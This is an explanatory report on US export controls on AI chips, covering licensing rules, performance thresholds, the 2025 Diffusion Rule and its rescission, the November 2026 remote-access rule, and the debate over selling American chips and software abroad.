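# US Export Controls on AI Chips since the Diffusion Rule: Country Deals, Diversion to China and Full-Stack Export Packages

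## How the United States controls the export of AI chips

The United States requires companies to get a government license before exporting the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and many other countries. President Biden's administration introduced the controls in October 2022 to keep such chips from China's armed forces, widened them in October 2023, and issued a worldwide licensing system, the Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. President Trump's administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that system. On November 19, 2026, it removed most of the system from the regulations and added new limits on data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies. The legal framework behind the controls has changed much less than the policy.

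AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Data centers use thousands of them to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Under a recent executive order, US agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence".

### Why chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on chips, explained in the Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025) why it targets chips. A developer first designs a model's structure and then trains it on large quantities of data, while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Rivals can often find the structure in published work or reconstruct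 it, but to get their own weights they have to train a model, and training the most advanced models takes large clusters of advanced chips. A government that limits the supply of chips can therefore limit who trains such models, or at least slow their training.

The original reason for the controls was military. In the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited China's strategy of military-civil fusion, under which the state draws on civilian technology to modernize its defense. BIS expected military and intelligence services to use AI for faster decisions, logistics, electronic warfare and the surveillance of citizens. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* added cyberattacks, automatic target recognition and guidance for hypersonic missiles. These are mostly forecasts of what AI could do for an army, combined with the US intelligence community's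 assessment of China's intentions. The same chip can train a model that recommends films or one that picks out military targets, so BIS controls chips mainly by their computing power and by where and to whom they go, and relies less on what the buyer says they are for.

### Licenses and license exceptions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) works through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its authority. Congress exempted rules under that act from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comment first, so BIS can change how it treats a chip with immediate effect. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which eased sales of some chips to China, took effect on January 15, 2026, the day BIS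 published it. The agency's mission statement, included in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), lists national security alongside economic objectives and continued American leadership in technology. These goals conflict whenever a sale would earn money for an American company and strengthen a rival.

The EAR cover exports from the United States, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (changes of user or use within one foreign country). The rules therefore still apply after a chip's first sale. A dealer in Singapore who resells a controlled server to a buyer in China needs permission from the US government, just as Nvidia would.

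A license permits a particular transaction, and getting one can take a long time. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the procedure. Officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State can review an application, and each department can vote to deny it or to attach conditions. A large request may involve many rounds of questions to the company. If the departments disagree, the dispute can in theory go as far as the president.

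A license exception lets exporters ship a controlled item without a license if the shipment meets stated conditions. In October 2023, for example, BIS created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing for weaker data-center chips and powerful consumer chips. The exporter needed a written purchase order and could not ship to a military user. For a shipment to China, it also had to notify BIS at least 25 days ahead, and BIS could refuse.

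When an exporter needs a license, the outcome depends heavily on the standard of review BIS has set for that kind of application. Under a presumption of denial, officials expect to refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the chip, the buyer and the safeguards without presuming an answer. The EAR also have a presumption of approval, for cases where BIS mainly wants to see who is buying. Under the January 2026 rule, applications to export chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 from the United States to users in China or Macau get case-by-case review if the applicant supplies a list of certifications. Other applications for China, Macau and the arms-embargoed countries face a presumption of denial.

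The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the change to case-by-case review to bring about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when the outcome is open. However, an applicant can still be refused after meeting every published condition.

### Places, buyers and uses

A control can attach to a destination, to an end user or to an end use.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set license requirements by destination, using lists called Country Groups. Group A:5 contains the most favored countries. Group D:1 lists countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise missile concerns, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo, including China. A country can be in several groups at once. Since October 2023, exporters have generally needed a license to send advanced computing items (AI chips above set performance levels, and servers containing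 them) to any country in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country is also in A:5 or a second favored group, A:6. Macau is listed separately but treated the same as China.

End-user controls apply to a particular company or person, whatever country they are in. The best known is the Entity List, on which BIS names foreign parties that exporters may not supply without a license. End-use controls depend on what an item will be used for. The October 2022 rule, for instance, required a license for certain items meant for a supercomputer in China, including items that an exporter could have sent to another Chinese customer without one.

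Destination controls differ from controls on users and uses in what the exporter has to find out. A shipping address settles most questions about destination. Controls on users and uses generally apply when the exporter has "knowledge", which the Export Administration Regulations define to include awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes lists of "red flags" that should prompt further questions. A buyer can still evade these controls by hiding its owners or plans, even if it gives its true address, so BIS tends to combine the types of control. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the BIS rule of November 2026, placed a destination control on five more countries and an end-use control on data centers anywhere that serve Chinese companies on a large scale.

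### How the rules measure a chip

To decide which chips count as advanced, BIS uses a score called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Longer numbers are more precise and take more circuitry to handle. A multiplication and the addition that goes with it count as two operations, as they do in chip makers' own specifications.

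Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip introduced in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second in its most powerful version. Multiplying that figure by the bit length gives a score of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. With 16-bit numbers the chip performs about half as many operations, roughly 989.5 trillion per second, and 989.5 × 16 is also 15,832. The scores match because circuits that multiply one pair of 16-bit numbers can, roughly speaking, multiply two pairs of 8-bit numbers in the same time. If a chip's scores differ between precisions, the highest counts, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a slower mode. Nvidia also advertises 8-bit figures twice as high for the H100, but those assume "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip many zeros. The regulation counts only "dense" operations, in which no zeros are skipped.

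In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security set the main threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score. It also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls into the strictest category if its performance density is at least 5.92.

The second measure is meant to stop buyers from replacing one big chip with several small ones. If a manufacturer cut a design with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 810 square millimeters into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,600 and fall below the main threshold, but together they would do the work of the original. Each would still have a density of about 5.93, so the second test would catch all three. BIS also defined a tier of less powerful data-center chips that a buyer with enough money could still combine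 to train large models. It made these chips eligible for the notification procedure described above.

### Chips made abroad

The foreign direct product rule can extend the EAR to a chip that never enters the United States, such as one that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships straight to a data center in Dubai.

The rule has two tests. The first is how the chip was made. It must be the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant that is itself such a product or whose essential equipment is. Nearly all advanced chips meet this test, because their makers everywhere depend on American design software and machinery. The second test is where the chip is going. In the October 2023 version, it had to be bound for a country in D:1, D:4 or D:5 outside the favored groups, or for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever that company operated. The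 Diffusion Rule extended the destination test to the whole world, and the November 2026 rule kept the extension, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A foreign factory may not know whether a customer's design meets the thresholds, so BIS gave manufacturers a rule of thumb in 2023. If a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country orders a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (fast memory packed close to the processor), the factory should treat the order as very likely to need a license until it establishes otherwise.

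The foreign direct product rule lets the United States restrict exports from factories in other countries, but this strains diplomatic relations. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that using it broadly against foreign chips and equipment would be risky, because the United States also needs Japan and the Netherlands to keep chip-making machines from China.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS released the first set of controls on October 7, 2022. They covered advanced chips and the computers that contain them, supercomputers, and the equipment for making advanced chips. The licensing requirement for AI chips applied only to China and Macau.

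Within a year, BIS had identified several ways buyers could get around the 2022 controls. Some chips below the limits could train AI models nearly as well as those above them. Chips were also reaching China through other countries, and Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips and run data centers outside China. The October 2023 rule set new thresholds to address the first problem. To address diversion and the use of subsidiaries, it extended the licensing requirement to countries in groups D:1 and D:4, including the Gulf states and Central Asia. BIS wanted to review sales to these countries in advance rather than cut them off, so it put most applications under a presumption of approval.

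To control exports to foreign subsidiaries, the United States bases a license requirement on where companies have their headquarters. Since November 17, 2023, an exporter has needed a license to send advanced computing items anywhere in the world, including to close US allies, if it knows that the recipient or the recipient's ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The Diffusion Rule later moved the requirement for the strongest chips to a different part of the EAR, according to *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule, it became unclear whether the requirement still applied. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered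 Entities* (2026).

Since January 2026, a Chinese company can get case-by-case review for H200 chips going to a data center in China, but under the requirement it faces a presumption of denial for the same chips going to a data center in Malaysia. From the start, the requirement covered chips that a Chinese company received but not computing power that it rented from someone else's data center.

### Control, promotion and leverage

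Officials have used these powers strictly in some years and loosely in others. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) attributes this largely to money. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65 percent of American research and development, and NASA and the Defense Department were the only customers for semiconductors in the first four years of production. Technology companies therefore had little reason to fight the government over sales to the Soviet bloc. By 2024 the federal share had fallen to 19 percent, and in 2022 Chinese orders made up more than a fifth of Nvidia's sales. Technology companies now lobby against strict controls because the controls cost them a great deal.

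Policymakers face commercial pressure and also disagree about what the controls are for. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy distinguished three aims in US policy and read the Diffusion Rule as a compromise among them. The first, control, means keeping the largest computing clusters and the most powerful AI systems in the United States and a few close allies. The second, promotion, means getting American chips and AI services into as many foreign markets as possible. The third, leverage, means using access to chips to win concessions from other governments.

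The same legal instrument can serve more than one goal. A license requirement for every country works as control if officials presume denial, and as leverage if they let governments negotiate exemptions. To promote exports, officials would drop the requirement or make exceptions broad enough that few exporters have to apply. People who prioritize control favor limits on every country, those who prioritize promotion favor wide sales, and those who prioritize leverage want to bargain with one country at a time.

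## The case for limits on every country, and the Diffusion Rule

The fullest official argument for limiting chip sales to every country is the preamble to the Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration announced on January 13, 2025. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* called the rule highly ambitious. Earlier controls were based on the judgment that even a few advanced chips were dangerous in the hands of certain armed forces and intelligence services. In the preamble, BIS also raised concerns about very large numbers of chips in almost anyone's hands.

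### The argument

The argument starts from the large clusters needed to train the most advanced models. Over the previous decade, leading developers had increased the computing power used to train their largest models by many orders of magnitude, and they planned far larger clusters by 2030. BIS reasoned that, for a given model design, training with more computing power generally produces a better model. But it treated computing power as a proxy for capability, and acknowledged that private advances in algorithms had let some companies get more capability from the same hardware. A buyer with a smaller cluster might catch up in the same way, so limiting chips can slow rivals but doesn't guarantee staying ahead of them.

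The next premise is that chips sold anywhere can end up in China. BIS saw some risk of theft or diversion (the movement of exported chips to a user, place or purpose that the rules do not allow) even when it had vetted the buyer and the destination was an ally with strong export controls. As evidence, it cited public reporting on Chinese companies that had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without a license requirement. It did not estimate how many chips had been stolen or diverted. Exporters already needed a license for any sale to such a subsidiary, so a worldwide requirement would mainly give BIS information, before chips were exported, about where they were going and who would use them.

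BIS also saw a danger in large foreign clusters even if their chips are never moved elsewhere. A thief could copy the weights of a powerful model trained or stored there and send them around the world in moments. BIS argued that after one theft, nobody could easily stop further copying, and a terrorist group that obtained the weights might keep the model's abilities permanently. Slower diffusion would give the government time to understand the risks of each generation of models, and developers time to work on safeguards, before the largest clusters spread.

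BIS concluded from these premises that it had to govern both the quantity of chips and the security of the places that held them, in every country. If it controlled only some countries, a determined buyer could order from one without controls. Officials still supported exports. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the country must not "offshore this critical technology" and that the world's AI should run "on American rails". BIS likewise accepted that American developers might need big clusters abroad to stay ahead and to serve foreign customers. The rule therefore had to allow most chip exports and restrict only the largest concentrations.

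### Three groups of countries

BIS first required a license to send the strongest category of chips to any destination, then relaxed the requirement by different amounts for different countries.

For China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries, it relaxed nothing. Exporters still faced a presumption of denial.

The rule changed little in practice for 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The others were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS said it had chosen places whose governments had taken measures against diversion and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. A company located and headquartered in these countries or the United States could receive chips under a new license exception. The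 company had to certify once that it would not pass the chips to companies from elsewhere, or rent them to such companies for training the most powerful models.

Every other country fell under a cap. This group included Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and 17 of the European Union's 27 members, among them Poland and Portugal. Eligibility for the partner exception depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where its data center was, so an Indian company with a data center in Germany could not use it.

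BIS exempted some trade from the caps. Outside the embargoed countries, exporters could ship powerful consumer chips without a license. To protect supply chains, BIS also let private companies receive chips to develop, manufacture or store them.

### The caps in numbers

BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP). Dividing a limit by the H100's score of 15,832 gives the number of H100s it would allow. The table converts the rule's main limits for capped countries into H100s.

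| Route | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses, per country, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| Ordinary licenses, with government assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| National validated end user, per company per country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
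| National validated end user, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

A buyer in a capped country could use an exception for small orders, which covered up to 26.9 million TPP a year. The exporter had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. The buyer certified that it was still under its limit, and the exporter sent BIS a copy of the certificate within 30 days. For a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, the exporter had to notify BIS beforehand.

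Larger orders needed a license. BIS would presume approval until the country's licensed total for 2025 to 2027 reached 790 million TPP, and would refuse after that. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* rounds this cap to 50,000 chips per country, which agrees with the conversion from H100s. Because the cap limited computing power, a buyer who chose a chip twice as powerful could have half as many. Every country in the group had the same cap, including India and Malta.

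BIS could raise a country's cap by up to 100 percent if its government gave the United States suitable assurances that it would protect the chips. The list of countries that had given such assurances was empty when BIS published the rule.

Small orders did not count toward the country cap, which covered only licensed chips. Thirty unrelated buyers could each have taken the full small-order allowance and together imported about 51,000 H100s in a year, more than the country's ordinary cap for three years. The exemption helped honest buyers, such as a university or a hospital group, avoid the licensing system, but it also left an opening for a smuggler with enough front companies. To prevent this, BIS counted purchases by ultimate owner, but it relied on the buyers' own certificates to identify that owner.

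### Validated data centers

A validated end user is a company that BIS has vetted in advance, so exporters can supply it without a separate license for each transaction. BIS opened the validated end user program to data centers in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule divided it into universal and national versions.

Universal status was for companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 partner countries. With a single authorization, such a company could build data centers in any country outside the embargoed group. BIS allowed it to place no more than 25 percent of its computing power outside the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one non-partner country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. For example, an American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at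 least 500,000 at home. It could have placed up to 250,000 in non-partner countries, but with a limit of 70,000 in each, it would have had to build in at least four of them to use the full amount.

National status was open to companies from any country outside the embargoed group, but each authorization covered only one country. The limits for these companies rose from about 40,000 H100s at the start of 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS set each limit at the size of the cluster it expected leading developers to have needed about a year earlier. If training needed fewer chips than BIS expected, a company within its limit could have trained a model as good as the leaders', and if training needed more, the company would have fallen further behind than BIS intended.

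So one approved company could have held more than six times as many chips as its whole country could import under ordinary licenses, and its chips did not count toward the country's cap. Several such companies could have operated in the same country. The cap would have mainly constrained buyers who could not or would not meet the security conditions, and BIS said it hoped the caps would encourage companies to seek approval.

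Both kinds of status came with demanding conditions. BIS required data centers to follow the security controls of FedRAMP High, the strictest level in the US government's program for approving cloud services, and to have an outside assessor attest to this every year. It allowed no windows in the core server areas. Each site needed either 24-hour guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to screen staff and exclude people who had worked for the Chinese government or armed forces. They also had to send BIS a count of the chips at each facility twice a year and show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies.

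To get national status, an applicant also had to give BIS a list of its customers and explain how it could verify that the chips had stayed in the approved country. The guidelines also called for an arrangement between the two governments.

Approved companies needed permission to train the most powerful closed models outside the United States and the partner countries, and the rule separately required a license to export the weights of such models. BIS wanted to control where the largest clusters and the most valuable weights were located. It left ordinary access to AI services alone, so approved companies could still let customers in capped countries use finished models over a network.

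Security conditions like these address risks that a limit on quantity cannot, such as a dishonest employee or a hacker in a legally built data center. Their value would have depended on enforcement. BIS could inspect records and facilities and withdraw a company's status, but it relied on company reports and the outside assessors for routine supervision.

### Objections and replies

Foreign governments objected to the ranking of countries, and Morrison Foerster recalls protests from partners, allies and industry. Poland is a NATO member and India a security partner, and before the rule an exporter could generally ship advanced chips to either without a license. The rule put both under the same cap as countries that have no close relationship with the United States. A government could double its cap through assurances, and its companies could exceed it through national validated status. But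 the rule contained no procedure for a country to join the 18 partners, so even a government that did everything the United States asked would have kept its lower rank.

Companies complained about the rule's complexity, but the administration said it was simplifying licensing. The White House promised fewer hurdles for large and small orders, and BIS pledged to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days where appropriate. BIS expected the rule to produce only about 800 additional submissions and estimated that a form in its licensing system would take roughly half an hour. That estimate covers only the paperwork, not the cost of meeting the security conditions or the delays. A company with universal status had to notify BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a new data center, which is a long time in an industry that replaces its best chips every year or two. A large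 cloud company with a compliance department could probably have handled all this more easily than a small competitor.

According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, allies and leading American AI companies argued that the rule could weaken competitiveness and undermine innovation. A country that reaches its cap on American chips also has a reason to buy from Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend series of AI chips. Once the country's engineers have written software for those chips, it may not return to American ones.

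BIS had tried to discourage buyers from choosing Huawei. A data center operator that depended on advanced Chinese chips could not become a validated end user, so it would have given up the largest allocations of American chips. Whether this would have worked depends largely on how many chips Huawei could make and export. If Huawei had few to spare, a capped buyer would have had no real alternative, and the main cost of the caps would have been lost American sales. If it had many, strict caps could have helped Huawei build its foreign market.

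### The repeal announcement of May 2025

BIS gave exporters until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, but announced on May 13 that it would not enforce the rule. No exporter ever had to comply with the caps, so we cannot know from experience whether the caps would have reduced diversion or driven customers to Huawei.

The Trump administration's reasons for rescinding the rule closely matched the objections. According to Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged diplomatic relations. These reasons concern the drawbacks of worldwide limits and do not contradict the Biden administration's premise that chips can reach China through other countries. BIS issued new guidance on that problem the same day.

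Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three documents, including a policy statement on chips used to train AI models and advice to companies on preventing diversion. The advice included new red flags and recommended checks on customers. Crowell & Moring noted that BIS could treat a company's failure to follow it as an aggravating factor in a later enforcement case.

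The remaining document dealt with Chinese chips, specifically Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It relied on General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to deal in an item when they know that someone has violated the export regulations in connection with it. According to Mondaq, BIS believed that Huawei's chips had probably been developed or produced in violation of US controls. On that view, a company in Malaysia that bought Ascend chips could violate US law even if no American was involved in the sale. The Biden administration had made limiting the use of Chinese chips a condition for foreign data centers to receive more American ones. The Trump administration dropped the caps and warned buyers of legal liability.

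The legal status of the Diffusion Rule was confusing from the start. Crowell & Moring wrote that BIS had "formally rescinded" it, while Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* correctly described the rescission as only begun. BIS had told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations. BIS had promised to repeal the rule formally through a notice in the Federal Register and to issue a replacement, but it did not say when the replacement would come or what it would contain.

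Non-enforcement of the Diffusion Rule caused problems because the rule had absorbed the older license requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In late 2025, a seller with an order for H100s from such a subsidiary in Malaysia could conclude that it no longer needed a license. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* describes industry-wide confusion and a risk that companies had accidentally broken the law.

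BIS corrected this reading a year later, in its guidance of May 31, 2026. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, point out that the guidance also created a new uncertainty. "Bona fide" data center operators could keep using and servicing chips they already had "until further notice", but BIS did not define "bona fide" or indicate how long the reprieve would last. BIS also directed companies to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations, which Greenberg Traurig took as a possible sign of stricter enforcement to come.

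Suspending a published regulation by press release also raised a constitutional problem. On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the non-enforcement announcement was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. Under that act, a rule cannot formally take effect until the agency submits it to both houses of Congress and the head of the GAO. Rosenbaum and Levitt expected the finding to have little practical effect, because the GAO cannot compel BIS to enforce anything, but they thought it added to the confusion.

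BIS formally removed the Diffusion Rule only in November 2026, eighteen months after the announcement. It kept the exception for chip manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster.

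## The case for selling American AI widely

When the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, its AI advisers wanted as much of the world as possible to run on American chips and models. In June 2025 David Sacks, then the president's special adviser on AI and crypto, said the United States would have won the AI race if American technology made up about 80 percent of the world's computing power in five years, according to MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*. CIO Dive reported that he described losing as Huawei being everywhere, with 80 percent of the market. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed that "the metric is market share" and suggested measuring it by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) called this measure aspirational, because Chinese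 usage is especially hard to count.

### The argument

Supporters of selling American AI widely argue that foreign governments and companies will buy AI from Chinese companies if American ones can't supply it. Switching suppliers is expensive once a buyer has built on one company's chips and software, so whoever makes the early sales tends to get the later ones. The revenue pays for research that keeps American products ahead, and American standards spread with the products. If all this is right, the United States loses later sales, research funding and influence over standards when it refuses a sale, as well as the price of the chips.

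The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, makes the case for selling American AI widely in full in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*. Chipmakers had made parts of the case earlier. In January 2025, Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, wrote in *NVIDIA Statement on the Biden Administration's Misguided 'AI Diffusion' Rule* that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

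It is an empirical question whether refused buyers turn to China, how much switching costs them, how research spending responds to sales, and whether technical standards follow sales. Which standards are worth spreading is a question of values. Using market share to measure victory is a choice of goal, and sales figures cannot prove it right. An American chip in a foreign data center adds to that share no matter who uses it, so someone who worries mainly about which country trains the most powerful models could accept every empirical claim in the argument and still want to refuse some sales.

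### Other suppliers and scarce chips

There is some evidence that buyers who lose access to American chips go elsewhere. Bloomfield and Gordon cite research at the Federal Reserve that found Chinese companies replaced restricted American suppliers with others, including Chinese ones. But Chinese companies, unlike a bank in Brazil, have suppliers at home and a government that encourages them to buy domestically.

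China also makes so few AI chips that, as the America First Policy Institute concedes, its exports come largely at the expense of domestic use. So for now, a buyer who is denied American chips might well wait, or rent computing power from an American cloud company.

Supporters of wide sales reply that this will change as Chinese factories expand, and that foreign customers would help pay for the expansion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2026 that Huawei was already exporting its technology around the world (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*). The America First Policy Institute proposes slowing the expansion by stopping sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China. If that worked, American companies would face less competition abroad, but it would also be less urgent to sell to every willing buyer.

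American chips are scarce too, so a sale abroad may leave an American buyer waiting. Huang acknowledged a shortage in April 2026 in *Jensen Huang*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder and fills orders roughly as they arrive, though it may serve another customer first if a buyer's data center isn't ready.

Huang answered that manufacturing bottlenecks last two or three years at most, because suppliers build more once they see the demand. Nvidia is ordering more, with its supply commitments rising from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, objected that Huang says he can scale up with a few years' notice but repeatedly fails to scale up enough.

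Electricity shortages complicate the objection that exports displace American buyers. A company that can't get power for a new data center in the United States may lose nothing when chips go abroad, and may even use them there. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026), suggested that American companies struggling to build at home could take over computing power in countries such as Malaysia that the November 2026 rule closes to Chinese customers. Whether an export displaces an American user therefore depends on who rents the chips as well as where they are.

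### Why it costs money to change chips

Suppose a hospital group in Jakarta writes a program that looks for tumors in scans, and runs it on Nvidia chips. Its engineers write most of the program with PyTorch, a free library of AI routines. When the program multiplies two large tables of numbers, PyTorch calls routines in CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Nvidia has tuned these routines for its own hardware. PyTorch also works with other makers' chips, so the engineers could probably move the PyTorch code to those chips without rewriting much of it.

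One step runs too slowly, however, so the engineers write their own kernel in CUDA. A kernel is a small program that controls exactly how the chip performs an operation. Nvidia chips run threads, or parallel streams of instructions, in groups of 32, and the engineers arrange the data so that each group can fetch neighboring numbers from memory together. Huawei's Ascend chips can't run this kernel because they have different processing units, a different memory layout and their own programming tools. To switch, the hospital would have to rewrite and retune the kernel, then check that the new version still finds the same tumors. Its staff would also need to learn to find faults in an unfamiliar system.

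Suppose a hospital with a $10 million chip order needs ten engineers for a year to switch to Huawei, at $100,000 each. That costs $1 million, or 10 percent of the order, so Huawei would have to be at least 10 percent cheaper for the hospital to break even. A cloud company that spends $10 billion on chips and needs 500 engineers for a year at the same pay would spend $50 million on the switch, or 0.5 percent of its order. These numbers are invented, but software costs usually grow more slowly than hardware spending, so the biggest buyers can switch most easily.

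Nvidia's *2026 Annual Review* (2026) describes a "flywheel" in which CUDA attracts developers, their work creates new markets, and the growing number of machines in use attracts more developers. Huang compared this with x86 and ARM, two processor families that have kept their software and customers for decades.

Patel objected that leading AI companies already use several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Patel also said the five largest cloud companies account for 60 percent of Nvidia's revenue and have the resources to write their own kernels. Huang replied that most of the chips these companies buy serve outside customers, who want Nvidia because their software already runs on it. He called Anthropic a special case and said buyers in the Middle East or the global south would choose whatever worked best "out of the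 box".

Both could be right about different buyers. Small customers may be locked in while the companies with most of the computing power are not, and Sacks's target is measured in computing power. When Patel said he saw no evidence of large barriers to switching, Huang answered, "I am the evidence." Nvidia's success could be due to lock-in, but customers could also be free to leave and stay because its chips are better. Records of what migrations cost would show which explanation is right.

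AI itself may also reduce the work of switching away from Nvidia. Patel pointed out that kernels are easy to test for correctness and speed, which makes writing them a good task for AI. Huang said that Nvidia already uses a great deal of AI to write them. If AI cuts the hospital's year of work to a few weeks, the hospital will have much less reason to stay with Nvidia.

### Sales and research

The America First Policy Institute notes that the United States accounted for only about 19 percent of world chip demand in 2024, while American companies held about half the world market and made roughly three-quarters of their sales abroad. Those figures cover all chips, including the simple ones in cars and appliances. Demand for AI chips is much more concentrated in a few large cloud companies.

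Export controls cost chipmakers money. In April 2025 the government began requiring a license to export the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, to that market. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter (Nvidia, 2025). Federal Reserve research cited by Bloomfield and Gordon found that chip controls had reduced the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion.

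It is harder to show that Nvidia's research has suffered, because the company is not short of money for it. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier. It spent $9.2 billion on operating expenses, which include research, and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. At that rate, it would return as much to shareholders in a little over eight months as it spent on research and development from its founding to early 2026, about $76.7 billion. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming none from data center computing chips in China.

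Bloomfield and Gordon make a better argument, based on incentives. Companies invest more in inventions when they expect a larger market, and they plan research years ahead. Losing a market can therefore reduce research even when a company sells everything it can make. The economic evidence they cite shows that larger markets encourage research, and they infer that controls discourage it. That is plausible, but a company that doubles its revenue while selling almost nothing to China is a poor example of a shrinking market.

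They propose stricter controls combined with tax credits for the industries that lose sales, so a person can accept the link between sales and research and still oppose the sales.

### Standards and mixed systems

The America First Policy Institute uses mobile phones to illustrate how standards spread. Around 2000, the European GSM system competed with CDMA, an American one. CDMA was technically better by the institute's account, but GSM won over more companies and had more than 90 percent of the market by 2014. The example shows that a large base of users can beat a better product, but also that the losing technology can survive, since GSM's backers built their next generation of networks on a form of CDMA.

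The institute uses "standards" to mean both technical conventions, such as CUDA, and political values. It hopes American exports will counter Chinese models that refuse to discuss human rights or Tiananmen Square. But chips do not determine the politics of the models that run on them, and buyers can combine products from both countries. Transsion, Africa's largest smartphone company, made models from DeepSeek and Alibaba the default on its phones in 2025. The institute calculates that more than 40 percent of African smartphone users now get a Chinese model by default. It also cites research that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, have a share as high as 30 percent in the United States, where American chips are easy to buy.

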